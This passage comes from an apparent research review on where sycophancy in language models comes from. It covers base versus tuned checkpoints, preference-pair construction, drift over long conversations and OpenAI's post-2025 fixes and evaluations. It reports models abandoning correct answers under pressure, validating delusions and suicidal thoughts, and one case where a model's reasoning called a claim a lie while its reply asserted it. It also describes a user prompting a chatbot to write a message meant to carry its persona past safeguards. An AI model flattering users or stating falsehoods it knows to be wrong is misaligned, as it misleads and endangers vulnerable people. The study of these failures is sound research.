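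Both studies included the Llama 3.1 base model. In one, it changed its answer after 59 per cent of the argued rebuttals. In the other, by Yao and colleagues, it kept most of its answers when the user simply objected, but changed about half when the user named an alternative in the second turn, however firmly it had held them. For this model, most of the conflict between the studies disappears when the comparison is limited to cases where the user names a wrong answer.

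The form of the reply can also affect the results. Yang and colleagues had the models write free text and used another model to grade it. A weak model that works through a mathematics problem twice may get it wrong the second time without yielding to anyone. The transcript that the base models had to complete also ended with the words "Revised Answer:", after which a good predictor of text would predict a different answer from the one before. Yao and colleagues avoided this prompt and read letter probabilities instead, but this limited them to one-letter answers. They also had to exclude OLMo 2's base model from the second turn because it stopped answering with a letter.

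Yao and colleagues cite a conflicting result from Genadi and colleagues, in which base models with 3 to 4 billion parameters abandoned their answers about half the time under a bare challenge. The claim that base models resist such challenges therefore holds for the few that Yao and colleagues could measure, but may not hold for smaller models or other test formats.

Gupta, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases*, attribute more influence to later training, even for suggestions in the prompt. They tested base and released versions of five model families with seven kinds of misleading cue, such as a suggested answer, an irrelevant fact or a false record of the model's own earlier answer. In four families, the base model switched to the wrong answer on only 0.2 to 3.9 per cent as many questions as the released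 model. These counts of changed answers also depend on how many questions each model got right without the cue, and they could miss an influence too weak to change the answer. But in Yao and colleagues' test, the released models changed their answers less often than their base models. The two studies therefore still disagree about the direction of the change, possibly because they used different prompts and cues.

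"Alignment tuning" in the title covers everything after pre-training, including SFT. Gupta and colleagues also tested OLMo 2's intermediate checkpoints, where the share of known answers that a cue could overturn rose from 5.3 per cent in the base model to 57.7 per cent after SFT. This was the largest change between any two stages. Their results are evidence against pre-training as the main source, but not against imitation.

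The fifth family, Qwen2.5, was an exception. Its base model followed the cues on about one and a half times as many questions as its released version. Gupta and colleagues note that Qwen's developers used earlier chat models to filter some of the pre-training text and to write some of it. Pre-training may therefore have taught the base model to imitate chat models as well as people, giving it habits that other models acquire only later in training. Comparing checkpoints cannot test this explanation.

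### Sycophancy from pairs that no user rated

The strongest evidence that preference training is a source of sycophancy comes from Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*. They asked models 1,000 factual questions that every model in the study could answer, then challenged each answer in 11 ways, from "Are you sure?" to an appeal to research. OLMo 3 gave up 12 per cent of its correct answers after SFT and 32 per cent after preference training with DPO. Later training on verifiable rewards barely changed the rate.

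This increase did not come from user approval. For nearly half of OLMo 3's preference pairs, the developers took a reply from a large model, Qwen3-32B, and one from a very small model, Qwen3-0.6B, and labelled the large model's reply as better. For most of the others, GPT-4.1 judged replies from a pool of models. Large models usually write better replies, so the method is a cheap way to improve quality. But Qwen3-32B also capitulated 22.5 times as often as Qwen3-0.6B.

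DPO teaches a model to favour whatever distinguishes the preferred replies from the rejected ones. If one model wrote all the preferred replies and another all the rejected ones, the training pushes the student towards the first writer's habits and away from the second's. Blank and colleagues measured the difference between the two writers as

ln(*s*_C / *s*_R)

where *s*_C is the capitulation rate of the model that wrote the preferred replies and *s*_R is the rate of the model that wrote the rejected ones. Across 15 students trained on different pairs of writers, this number accounted for 76 per cent of the variation in the students' capitulation. With the original labels on the Qwen pairs, the student gave up 35 per cent of its answers. With the labels reversed, it gave up 0.6 per cent, far fewer than before preference training.

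Following Shapira and colleagues' theory, Blank and colleagues looked for a bias towards agreement in the preference labels and found none. Only 11 examples in the dataset contained a factual correction from the user, and the model did not wrongly back down in any of them. An automated judge found agreement with the user in 5.9 per cent of preferred replies and 6.4 per cent of rejected ones. When only one reply in a pair endorsed a user's false premise, it was preferred just 10.6 per cent of the time. Removing the 60,000 pairs that seemed most responsible for the behaviour did not reduce it, which suggests that weak traces of it were spread across the data.

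Preference training does not always do this. Tülu 3's capitulation rate fell slightly after DPO. Its developers had used a GPT model to choose among replies from many models. When Blank and colleagues rebuilt the preference pairs with the two Qwen models, the rate rose to more than double the SFT level. All three studies that tested Tülu 3's stages found a fall after its official preference training, though they used different questions and objections.

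Blank and colleagues measured whether student models with 7 to 8 billion parameters gave in to users on quiz questions, so their result may not extend to emotional validation. But it distinguishes preference training from training on human approval, which much of the dispute had treated as the same thing. A preference-training stage can make a model more sycophantic even when no person preferred a sycophantic reply, and removing thumbs-up and thumbs-down data would not prevent that.

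### From open models to GPT-4o

OpenAI trained GPT-4o in the same broad stages as the open models, so GPT-4o may also have learned by imitation to validate people, before any training on user approval. That would fit the November 2024 version's high rate of validation.

Model size is one reason for caution, since Yang and colleagues tested no model with more than 8 billion parameters. Yao and colleagues repeated their tests of prompt suggestions on base and released models with up to 72 billion parameters and found similar effects, but they did not report a test of capitulation at that size. OpenAI has not published GPT-4o's size, and nobody outside the company can run the stage-by-stage test on it without its intermediate checkpoints.

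The difference in preference training is more serious. Blank and colleagues report that the preference pairs used for OLMo 3 and Tülu 3 came largely from models that judged or wrote the replies. Yang and colleagues found that training of this kind often adds little sycophancy to what SFT has taught, but their results cannot establish how much a signal from hundreds of millions of ChatGPT users would add. Williams and colleagues' therapy simulations suggest that the effect of such a signal can be large. SFT may also increase this effect, since an approval signal adds the most percentage points when a model already validates people about half the time.

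User approval may also have influenced the model through its example replies, if older models trained on users' ratings wrote some of them. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that models wrote a sizeable part of the open SFT data, and that those models had already had preference training. Suppose training on users' ratings raises the share of replies in which an older assistant validates a certain message from 8 per cent to 20 per cent. If that assistant then writes the examples for its successor, the successor may start at about 20 per cent before users have rated any of its replies. Testing the successor's checkpoints would trace the habit back only as far as SFT.

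Some evidence suggests that the warmth of SFT replies does not come from people in general. Human respondents in ELEPHANT validated 19 per cent of those who asked for advice, whereas the SFT checkpoints validated 65 to 84 per cent. In a check they call preliminary, Yang and colleagues found that the Stanford Human Preferences dataset, which consists of replies by Reddit users, scored lower on the sycophancy direction than both the SFT data and the preference data of all three families. Paid writers instructed to be supportive could produce a similar gap, so the gap does not prove that the warmth came from older models.

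Blank and colleagues come closest to testing inheritance by imitation. They trained OLMo 3's SFT checkpoint to copy the preferred replies, without showing it the rejected ones. Capitulation rose less than half as much as under DPO, but it rose even though the replies contained no visible examples of it. A stricter experiment would train three copies of one base model on answers to the same prompts. The first copy would learn from answers written by people, the second from those of a model before it was trained on user approval, and the third from those of the same model afterwards. If the third copy validated delusional messages more often than the second, the difference would be an effect of approval training passed on through imitation. OpenAI could run this experiment with GPT-4o's predecessors, and would also learn whether the replies it still trains on carry habits from the models it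 has withdrawn.

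## Drift in long conversations

A checkpoint that answers a deluded user well at the start of a conversation may still validate him later, although nothing in its weights has changed. A model with weights θ draws its reply at turn *t* from the distribution

π_θ(*y*ₜ | *s*, *u*₁, *y*₁, *u*₂, *y*₂, …, *u*ₜ)

where *s* is the system prompt, each *u* is a message from the user and each earlier *y* is one of the model's own replies. At turn 200 θ is the same as at turn 1. The text after the bar has grown from perhaps a thousand tokens to tens of thousands, and the user and the model wrote almost all of it.

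### From turn 1 to turn 200

Suppose the user in the medication example starts by writing about the hidden messages, and the model gives the better reply, urging him to call his doctor. At turn 2 he answers that the doctor never listened to him. The model reasonably expresses sympathy, and that reply becomes part of the input for turn 3.

By turn 20, the user has described a number plate that matched his birthday, and the model has called this a striking coincidence. That remark would do little harm by itself, but pre-training taught the model to continue text in keeping with what came before, which now includes an assistant calling the signs striking. By turn 60, the model has stopped writing "what you experience as messages" and writes "the messages", as he does. At turn 120, he asks for a table of the messages sorted by date. The model makes one because making tables is an ordinary task,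 but the table makes his belief look like data.

At turn 200, the user says he will never take the medication again and asks for help with a letter telling his sister. After 199 exchanges in which he and the model worked on the messages together, a warm, well-written letter is a far more natural continuation than the advice the model gave at turn 1.

As a conversation grows, the text that might restrain the model makes up less of the input. If the system prompt has 1,000 tokens and each exchange adds 400, the system prompt is most of the input at turn 1 and about 1 per cent of it at turn 200. The model can still use the system prompt, and distance alone does not determine how much a passage influences a reply. But 80,000 tokens of conversation now set an example contrary to any safety instruction in it. The model's own good advice from turn 1 is just as far back, and ChatGPT's software may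 drop that advice altogether if the conversation outgrows the context window.

Opening a new chat would clear all of this if nothing carried over. According to *Recalling Too Well* (2026), memory systems usually extract short snippets from a conversation, retrieve the ones that seem relevant to a later message, and insert them into the new context. A snippet such as "has been decoding messages since stopping medication" would preserve the user's premise but omit the model's early doubts. The paper reports that memory systems may increase sycophancy, and OpenAI had also seen this in some cases by the time of the April update.

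A user can also carry context into a new conversation by hand. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asked a chatbot for a ritual message that would preserve its personality despite the safeguards. The chatbot wrote one, and the user kept refining it and pasting it into new conversations. The chatbot eventually claimed that the message had caused "emergent behavior".

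OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards can weaken in long exchanges. The company sees far more long conversations than any outside researcher, so its statement is good evidence that the problem exists in ChatGPT. Researchers need experiments to measure how fast the problem grows and whether validation grows with it.

### More turns without more drift

A long conversation will usually contain more bad replies than a short one even if the model doesn't drift. If a model validates a delusion in 1 per cent of its replies, whatever came before, 87 per cent of 200-turn conversations will contain at least one validating reply. Drift means that the earlier conversation makes the model more likely to give a validating reply to the same message. Developers can measure a constant tendency by testing single messages, but they will miss drift that way.

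In an early multi-turn benchmark, *Measuring Sycophancy of Language Models in Multi-turn Dialogues*, Hong, Byun and colleagues (2025) put 17 models through five turns of scripted pushback and recorded when each first gave way. GPT-4o held an assigned side in a debate until turn 4.67 on average. On questions that implicitly assumed a stereotype, its average was 1.23, so it often failed before the conversation had much history. *FIGS* (2026), a later benchmark paper, objects that the scripted user never offers a valid reason, so every change of position counts as a failure. It also argues that labelling each reply separately misses cases where a model gradually accommodates the user without changing sides.

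In *TRUTH DECAY*, Liu, Akalin and colleagues (2025) challenged three small models up to seven times on multiple-choice questions. On a hard test with ten options per question, Llama 3.1 8B was right 32 per cent of the time after one challenge like "Are you sure?", 9 per cent after three and 4 per cent after seven. The rate of loss slowed, with the model losing nearly half of its remaining correct answers per challenge between the first and third, and less than a fifth per challenge after that. Instructing the models not to agree with the user made little difference.

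Models can give in as early as the second turn, and Yao and colleagues caution that they may behave differently in longer exchanges. The longest such test so far is in *SPINE* (Tang, Wei and colleagues, 2026), where a language model played a user who is certain of something false and never concedes. After reading each reply, it picked one of 24 tactics and wrote a new one-sentence challenge. The conversation ended when the tested model asserted the false claim in its own voice, or at turn 25. The test used 100 questions based on false facts and 100 based on stereotypes.

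The next table covers the false facts. The first two columns of figures are cumulative, as Tang and colleagues report them, and include the 2 to 8 questions on which a model failed to state the correct position at turn 1. The other columns, calculated from their results, show how many of the conversations that had not yet collapsed did so during each block of turns.

| Model | Collapsed by turn 5 | By turn 25 | Turns 2–5 | 6–10 | 11–15 | 16–20 | 21–25 |
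|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51% | 97% | 48% | 86% | 43% | 25% | 0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 50% | 92% | 46% | 52% | 38% | 33% | 20% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42% | 74% | 40% | 34% | 21% | 7% | 7% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25% | 65% | 23% | 27% | 15% | 11% | 17% |

The cumulative figures support the paper's conclusion that a five-turn test misses many failures, but they don't show that the models became weaker as the conversation went on. The first five turns contain four challenges and the next five contain five. The risk per challenge was about the same in both blocks for DeepSeek and GPT-5.6 Terra, and only Gemini's clearly rose, to about twice its earlier level. After turn 10, the risk was generally lower for all four models, though Gemini had only seven conversations left by then. The other result that resembles drift is GPT-5.6 Terra's on the stereotypes, where it never collapsed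 in the first five turns but collapsed in 10 of 100 conversations over the next five.

A falling risk doesn't disprove drift either. The questions on which a model gives in most easily drop out first, so later blocks contain the ones on which it is hardest to sway. The simulated user also had to find a new argument every time and may have used up its best ones early. To measure the effect of conversation history, an experimenter would have to send the same challenge early in some conversations and late in others.

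Some of Tang and colleagues' other results fit poorly with the idea that pressure gradually wears a model down. A weakening of the model's position did not reliably predict a later collapse. The latest message mattered a good deal. The model's position weakened on 44 per cent of turns with an emotional appeal, compared with 22 per cent with plain disagreement and 20 per cent with faulty logic. In four models that expose written reasoning, the reasoning still contained the correct answer in 50 to 89 per cent of the collapses examined. In one case, DeepSeek agreed at turn 12 that traffic lights weigh the cars above them, but in its reasoning it called this a lie and planned a correction that it left out of the reply.

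Not all users are insistent. The man in the medication example mostly confides in the model and asks for help, and he may never need to argue. *SPINE*'s strict definition of collapse would also miss much of what the model tells him. In one case, a model told a user to act as if everyone in a country were out to get them. The judge scored the model's position at only 1 out of 4 and flagged the advice as discriminatory, but the reply did not count as a collapse.

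### The same question after different histories

Studies can identify drift by keeping the final message fixed and varying what comes before it. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) collected two weeks of ordinary conversation between 38 American students and GPT-4.1 Mini, averaging 90 queries and about 34,000 tokens per student. They then asked five models for advice on ten personal conflicts adapted from Reddit posts in which the community had blamed the poster. A reply counted as sycophantic if it gave no hint that the user had done something wrong.

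Each model answered under three conditions: with no context, with a student's whole conversation as context, and with a short memory profile that software generated from that conversation. The changes in the table are in percentage points.

| Model | Sycophantic with no context | Change with conversation | Change with memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |
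| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | Not significant |
| GPT-5.1 | 41% | Not significant | Not significant |

For three of the five models, a short profile had a much larger effect than the tens of thousands of tokens it was drawn from, so the length of the context can't be the main cause. The profile came with an instruction to personalise the answer, and Jain and colleagues suspect that this instruction mattered more than the information about the user. If they are right, a company can make the effect larger or smaller by changing how it presents memories to the model.

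The researchers also tried a context of the same length made up of unrelated factual and writing tasks, with no user to please. Sycophancy still rose by 15 points in Llama 4 Scout and 9 points in Gemini 2.5 Pro. Llama's figures are shaky because its output degenerated into nonsense after many of the long contexts, and the researchers had to exclude those cases. Gemini's result suggests that long text alone can increase sycophancy somewhat, though the student's own conversation increased it slightly more and the memory profile far more.

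These students asked about coursework, recipes and travel. *DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) used real chat logs from 18 people who had experienced delusions and psychological harm while using chatbots, divided into 589 stretches of up to 20 messages. For each user message, the tested model received the original transcript up to that point and wrote one reply, which a second model scored for behaviours such as endorsing a delusion. The reply was not added to the conversation, so every tested model received the same history.

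To measure the effect of context, the researchers included more of the original conversation before the same stretch of messages. With 350 extra messages, the rate of failing to discourage self-harm after a user expressed suicidal thoughts rose from 30.0 to 41.1 per cent. The user's latest message was of the same kind in both conditions, so a tendency that did not depend on context would not produce this rise.

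The model's copying of its own earlier replies probably doesn't fully explain the effect of the added context. When the researchers controlled for how often the behaviour had already occurred in those replies, each additional 100 messages was still associated with about 4 points more delusional behaviour and about 6 points more behaviour that presents the chatbot as a friend or lover. Replies discouraging harm fell by about 4 points. The user's messages also accumulate, and in these logs they are full of delusional claims.

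Sycophancy, as *DelusionEval* defines it, did not detectably change with conversation depth. The paper counts endorsing a delusion as delusional behaviour and reserves "sycophancy" for behaviour such as praising the user or attributing grand significance to the user's ideas. A model may thus flatter a user about equally throughout a conversation while becoming more likely to endorse the user's delusions, which is the danger for someone in the medication user's position.

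### Drift away from the assistant persona

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), a team that included Anthropic researchers, looked for drift in models' internal activations. They recorded the activations of three open models playing 275 roles, ranging from consultant to ghost. For each model, they subtracted the average activation across the roles from the average during ordinary assistant behaviour. The difference is a direction in activation space, and a reply's position along it shows how closely the model is keeping to its usual persona.

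They then had other models play users in conversations of up to 15 turns, with 100 conversations on each of four subjects. The tested models stayed close to the assistant persona during coding and writing tasks, but moved well away from it in therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI. This pattern held for all three tested models and all three models that played users. Subject therefore mattered more than the number of turns, at least within 15 turns. The finding agrees with older work on persona drift. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) summarises one such study, in which LLaMA-2-70B drifted significantly within eight rounds of conversation with itself.

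Lu and colleagues found that the content of the user's latest message predicted much of where the next reply fell on the axis (R² between 0.53 and 0.77, where 1 would be perfect prediction), but little of the change from the previous reply (R² of 0.10). They found little support for the explanation that each reply starts where the last one left off and moves a little further. A model that had moved far from the assistant persona could therefore return to it when the user asked a practical question.

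This result weakens the idea of drift as momentum, but a conversation's history could still have an indirect effect. The model's earlier replies can influence its later ones by changing what the user writes next. The medication user, for example, asks for the letter to his sister because of the conversation he has just had, and Lu and colleagues acknowledge that each message depends on its context. A replay with fixed messages, as in *DelusionEval*, excludes this indirect effect, while a live conversation includes it but makes it hard to separate from other effects.

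Distance from the assistant persona is also different from validation. A model playing an angel and a model playing a demon were about equally far from the persona, but the demon gave more harmful answers. Across roles, distance at one turn correlated moderately with harmful answers at the next (between 0.39 and 0.52). An intervention provides better evidence that distance itself matters. When the researchers prevented activations from moving too far from the assistant end, without retraining the model, harmful answers to prompts that assign a dangerous role fell by nearly 60 per cent with no loss on tests of ability. In one simulated conversation with a distressed user, Llama 3.3 70B drifted until it encouraged suicidal thoughts, and the same limit on its activations mitigated this.

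### Logs of delusional conversations

Chat logs can show what happened to real users, which simulations can't. Moore and colleagues studied the logs of 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots, covering 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations. Where the researchers could identify the chatbot's model, it was mostly GPT-4o. They read samples of the logs, defined 28 behaviours and had a language model label every message. The labels matched the majority view of human annotators 78 per cent of the time.

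Chatbots showed some form of sycophancy in more than 70 per cent of their messages. Half of the conversations had no more than 14 messages, but the average was about 82, so a minority of very long conversations supplied most of the text. A behaviour this common might well have been present from the start. If so, much of the sycophancy these people received came from a constant tendency repeated over thousands of messages.

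Some behaviours did correlate with conversation length. After either the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest, the rest of the conversation was on average more than twice as long as after other messages. When a user expressed such interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely to express it within the next three messages and 3.9 times as likely to claim or imply that it was sentient. The researchers suggest that safeguards on these topics may degrade over many turns. But a person falling in love with a chatbot has reasons to keep talking, and it is impossible to tell from the logs whether the behaviour lengthened the conversations or the length encouraged the behaviour. The sample also consists entirely of people who came to harm, so it can't be used to estimate how common these behaviours are among users in general.

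One of the best-known cases, Allan Brooks's conversation with ChatGPT in May 2025, took place after the rollback. According to Jain and colleagues' summary, he became convinced over 300 hours that he had discovered a new mathematical formula and was a real-life superhero. The withdrawn checkpoint could not have contributed, except through any text that memory carried over from late April. Returning users to an earlier version therefore did not prevent a severe case of validation within weeks.

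The length of the conversation is not proof of drift, since a constant tendency would also have had many chances to appear in 300 hours. If ChatGPT would already have called an amateur's idea a breakthrough on the first evening, the later hours may have deepened the user's conviction without changing the model's behaviour much. A researcher could test this by sending claims the user made near the end to the same checkpoint with no history, with the first day's messages, and with the full transcript. A steep rise in enthusiasm across the three conditions would indicate drift, while enthusiastic replies in all three would point to a fault that a short test could have caught.

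### Whether a rollback can reach drift

A rollback could affect drift even though drift happens while the weights stay fixed, because the weights determine how a model responds to its context. Every chat model conditions on the whole conversation, but one may be influenced much more than another by a user's delusion or by its own earlier agreement.

*DelusionEval* found large differences between models given the same histories. GPT-4o produced delusional behaviour in 50.3 per cent of replies, GPT-4 Turbo in 32.3 per cent and GPT-5.4 in 15.6 per cent. A version of Grok 4.20 had the highest rate, about 70 per cent. GPT-4 Turbo is older than GPT-4o, so an earlier model can be the safer one. Jain and colleagues' null result for GPT-5.1 suggests that a long personal context need not make a model more agreeable, at least in ordinary disputes.

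Most of these figures compare levels of behaviour at one length. A rollback could lower the level without making the model drift less, as a simple invented model shows. Let *v* be the share of validating replies among the model's earlier replies in the context, and suppose that the next reply validates the user with probability

*a* + *bv*

Here *a* is the rate at the start of a conversation, and *b* measures how strongly the model's earlier replies influence its later ones. In a long enough conversation, the rate settles at *a* / (1 − *b*). Suppose a withdrawn version validates 20 per cent of opening messages and a restored one validates 8 per cent. If *b* is 0.7 for both, their long-run rates are 67 and 27 per cent. In this example, the rollback also helps in long conversations, even though it leaves the conditioning unchanged.

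If the restored version had a *b* of 0.9, however, its long-run rate would be 80 per cent. It would do better than the withdrawn version in every short test but worse with the people who talk to it the most. Nothing is known about how GPT-4o's March and April versions compared on drift. OpenAI chose the earlier version because it was available and less flattering, and has not reported testing either one for drift before the swap.

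By the same formula, if 67 per cent of the replies in an ongoing conversation validate the user when the restored version takes over, its first reply will do so with a probability of 55 per cent, compared with 8 per cent in a new chat. The rate then declines as the restored version adds its own replies, but users whose conversations contain the most validation, and who most need a different answer, wait longest for one.

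The formula does not account for how the user reacts to the model. A user whose model keeps expressing doubt may become less certain, stop raising the subject, or argue harder. *DelusionEval* has a related limitation, because a newer model had to continue from replies that mostly came from GPT-4o and that it might never have written. In a live conversation, a less validating checkpoint would produce a different history from the first turn, so replays may understate the effect of changing the weights. They may also overstate it, because a determined user can write much of the validating text themselves.

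## What changes to reward signals and launch tests can reach

A rollback only restores an earlier model, so any further improvement had to come from how OpenAI trained and tested later ones. On 29 April 2025, OpenAI promised to change its use of feedback to "heavily weight long-term user satisfaction", to steer training and system prompts away from sycophancy, and to let more users try models before release. On 2 May, it also promised to make sycophancy evaluations part of the launch process and to give hands-on testing more weight. Under the new process, problems with a model's honesty, reliability or personality could block a launch on testers' impressions alone, "even when metrics like A/B testing look good".

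### Satisfaction over a longer period

OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) says that by August the company had "changed how we use feedback" and was improving its measures of long-term usefulness. The post does not explain whether OpenAI had dropped the thumbs signal, given it less weight or corrected it. It names one long-term measure, whether people come back daily, weekly or monthly, and OpenAI treats a return visit as a sign that ChatGPT was useful. But employees told the New York Times that the version OpenAI withdrew in April had also done well on daily return, so this measure would not have exposed the problem.

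Asking users to rate a reply later catches some errors, because events can correct the user in the meantime. Someone who put $30,000 into a novelty product will know within a year that the plan was bad, and may then give a low rating to the reply that praised it. But a delusion tends to resist such correction, and after three months the medication user may be more convinced than before and more grateful to the model. In the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, people whose model had affirmed them trusted it more and were more inclined to use it again, so from outside they would look like satisfied long-term users.

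Some users never give the later rating, including those who recover and stop using ChatGPT and those who die. Long-term satisfaction therefore avoids the bias of approval only when users find out that the model misled them and are still using ChatGPT to report it. In other cases, someone else, such as a clinician, has to judge the reply.

The product also kept using signals of user approval. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes a router that picks which model answers each message and keeps learning from real use, including when users switch models and which replies they prefer. If people prefer the more flattering of two models, the router may learn to send them to that model, even though it writes no replies itself. The router also learns from measured correctness, which could counteract this, but not in a conversation about a marriage, where there is little to measure.

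### A sycophancy score in GPT-5's training

OpenAI's most direct change to the reward came with GPT-5, released on 7 August 2025. OpenAI scored the model's replies for sycophancy, using conversations representative of ChatGPT's traffic, and used the scores as a reward signal. This added a term to the weighted sum that can offset any remaining contribution from user approval. OpenAI did not publish the term's weight or its definition of a sycophantic reply, or say whether people or a model assigned the scores.

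OpenAI measured the result offline and online. The offline evaluation used a fixed set of messages that resemble real traffic and could draw out a bad reply. The latest GPT-4o scored 0.145, GPT-5's fast model 0.052 and its reasoning model 0.040, where lower is better. The scale is undefined, so 0.145 does not necessarily mean that 14.5 per cent of replies were sycophantic. In a random sample of replies from early online A/B tests, sycophancy was 69 per cent less common with the fast model than with GPT-4o among free users, and 75 per cent less common among paying users. OpenAI called these figures preliminary and gave no absolute rates.

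OpenAI had withdrawn the April update more than three months before this improvement, so the rollback had evidently left sycophancy that further training could reduce. It is less certain that the new reward signal caused the improvement, because GPT-5 differed from GPT-4o in many other ways and OpenAI has not published results for a version trained without the signal. If a similar grader produced both the training scores and the test scores, the test would also miss the kinds of sycophancy that the grader missed in training. On ELEPHANT, GPT-5 validated people less than the November GPT-4o did but accepted more of their unsupported assumptions, which a grader that mainly detected praise could have missed.

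*LLM Spirals of Delusion*, by Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, independently tested ChatGPT itself. Simulated users with conspiracy theories, pseudo-scientific ideas or signs of psychosis and mania held 20-turn conversations with GPT-4o and GPT-5, and two research assistants graded every reply. The study used 14 opening prompts with each model in both the API and the chat interface. In the chat interface, GPT-4o showed about three times as much harmful behaviour per turn as GPT-5, after weighting each instance by its strength. The two models suggested outside help about equally often, but GPT-4o's suggestions peaked at turn 4 and then declined, while GPT-5's increased until near the end.

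GPT-5 still flattered users and rarely pushed back. The study had only 14 conversations in each condition, and its two graders agreed moderately (a correlation of 0.41 across the eight behaviours), so it supports the direction of the effect OpenAI claimed more strongly than its size.

### The October 2025 update

GPT-5 had a low sycophancy score but did not handle delusions well. On 3 October 2025, OpenAI updated ChatGPT's default model to respond better to people in distress, and OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) compares it with the version of 15 August. The comparison uses a metric called "not_unsafe", the share of replies in which a grading model finds nothing that OpenAI's policies disallow. On difficult conversations in which the user showed signs of delusion, psychosis or mania, the August version scored 0.273 and the October version 0.926.

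OpenAI built this test around cases that its existing models handled badly, which partly explains the low August score. A replacement that was no better overall would still tend to score higher on these cases, because they were chosen for its predecessor's failures. The rise is still too large to dismiss, and the August score shows that a model trained against sycophancy could fail most of a test about delusions.

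The better-known claim appears in OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), which puts the fall in undesired replies at 65 to 80 per cent. An undesired reply here is one that does not fully comply with the guides OpenAI wrote, with advice from clinicians, on how its models should behave in such conversations. The baseline is GPT-5 as it stood in August, not GPT-4o. OpenAI published two other measures alongside this estimate:

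| Subject | Fall in undesired replies in live traffic, from August GPT-5 | Compliant replies on hard test cases, August and October GPT-5 | Fall in undesired replies as rated by clinicians, from GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis and mania | 65% | 27% → 92% | 39% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 65% | 77% → 91% | 52% |
| Emotional reliance | About 80% | 50% → 97% | 42% |

The live-traffic figures are OpenAI's estimates, and a model graded the hard test cases. For the last column, psychiatrists and psychologists rated about 1,800 replies. OpenAI had assembled the network they belonged to, so they were not independent of the company. They agreed on whether a reply was desirable in 71 to 77 per cent of cases. Two raters who each rejected half of the replies at random would agree in 50 per cent.

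The clinicians' ratings showed a smaller improvement than either of the other measures. If the August GPT-5 was no worse than GPT-4o in these conversations, the October model should have improved at least as much on GPT-4o as on the August model. Different test cases may explain the gap, but the automated grader may also have graded more leniently than the clinicians did.

OpenAI also estimated that its latest models kept "over 95% reliability" in long conversations, on a new set of examples chosen because models were likely to fail them. It did not define reliability or say how long the conversations were. Its charted results come from conversations in which the user asks for instructions for suicide or self-harm. They don't show whether a model that refuses those requests late in a conversation would also avoid telling the user that his family would be better off without him.

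When it released the update, OpenAI estimated that 0.07 per cent of users active in a given week show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and that 0.15 per cent have conversations with explicit indicators of suicidal planning or intent. Altman reported 800 million weekly users that month, so these shares come to roughly 560,000 and 1.2 million people. But an A/B test with 100,000 participants would include only about 70 people with possible signs of psychosis or mania. A change that harmed all of them would hardly move the average rating, so a launch test has to seek out such conversations or simulate them.

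### The 2026 models

OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes training ChatGPT to interpret an ordinary-looking request in the light of earlier signs of distress. In OpenAI's tests on long, simulated high-risk conversations, the model gave the intended safe reply 50 per cent more often in cases of suicide and self-harm and 16 per cent more often in cases of harm to others. Without the starting rates, a 50 per cent improvement could mean a rise from 20 to 30 per cent or from 60 to 90. The work did not cover delusions.

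By the summer OpenAI was testing models against simulated users who respond to what the model writes and try to draw it into bad behaviour. This suits drift better than a fixed transcript does, because the model's own replies shape the rest of the conversation. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the system card for the models it released in ChatGPT on 6 August, gives the share of the assistant's messages that did not violate its safety policies:

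| Subject | GPT-5.5 Instant, June | GPT-5.6 Sol, August | GPT-5.6 Luna, August |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental health | 99.1% | 98.1% | 97.7% |
| Emotional reliance | 98.9% | 96.1% | 96.5% |
| Self-harm | 96.7% | 90.1% | 91.1% |

Because the score counts messages, many conversations can contain a violation even when the score is high. If 1.9 per cent of messages violate policy and the violations fall at random, about a third of 20-reply conversations will contain at least one. Violations probably cluster, which would make that share smaller.

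In the self-harm test, the share of violating messages rose from 3.3 per cent with the June model to 9.9 per cent with GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI called this a statistically significant regression but released the model, noting that its online experiments had found no increase in undesirable replies. It promised to keep monitoring and to investigate why the two kinds of test gave different results.

This decision partly resembles the one in April 2025, when OpenAI also had a warning from one kind of test and reassurance from live users. The reassurance was better this time because the online experiments counted undesirable replies rather than measuring whether users liked them. The simulated users were also deliberately extreme. But rare failures are hard to detect in live traffic. OpenAI estimated in 2025 that 0.05 per cent of messages, or 500 in a million, contain indicators of suicidal thoughts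 or intent. If the failure rate for those messages rose from 0.2 to 0.6 per cent, the number of bad replies to them in a sample of a million messages would rise from one to three. The card does not give the size of the experiments, so outsiders can't tell whether the experiments could have detected such a change.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published on 3 September, reports that Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol on all three subjects and in conversations where the danger isn't apparent from any single message. The card's safety and health sections give no sycophancy score, and the contents page of the August card lists no sycophancy evaluation. OpenAI had promised to run such evaluations before launches, and may well be running them, but it did not promise to publish them. As a result, the public can't track sycophancy results from GPT-5 to the current models as it can track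 self-harm results.

Independent tests of 2026 models have produced mixed results. GPT-5.4 did far better than GPT-4o on *DelusionEval*, but in the *SPINE* test GPT-5.6 Terra eventually asserted most of the false facts that simulated users pressed on it. OpenAI's models may therefore have improved more at recognising delusions than at resisting pressure to state falsehoods. Such results can also go out of date without notice. When Kirgis and colleagues tested the same OpenAI API endpoint two months apart, the model's behaviour had completely reversed.

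### A penalty for agreement

OpenAI has not published how strongly its sycophancy score counted in training. Shapira and colleagues work out how strong such a correction would need to be. Their agreement penalty subtracts an amount λ from the reward whenever a reply endorses the user's false belief:

corrected reward = *r*(*x*, *y*) − λ · *A*(*x*, *y*)

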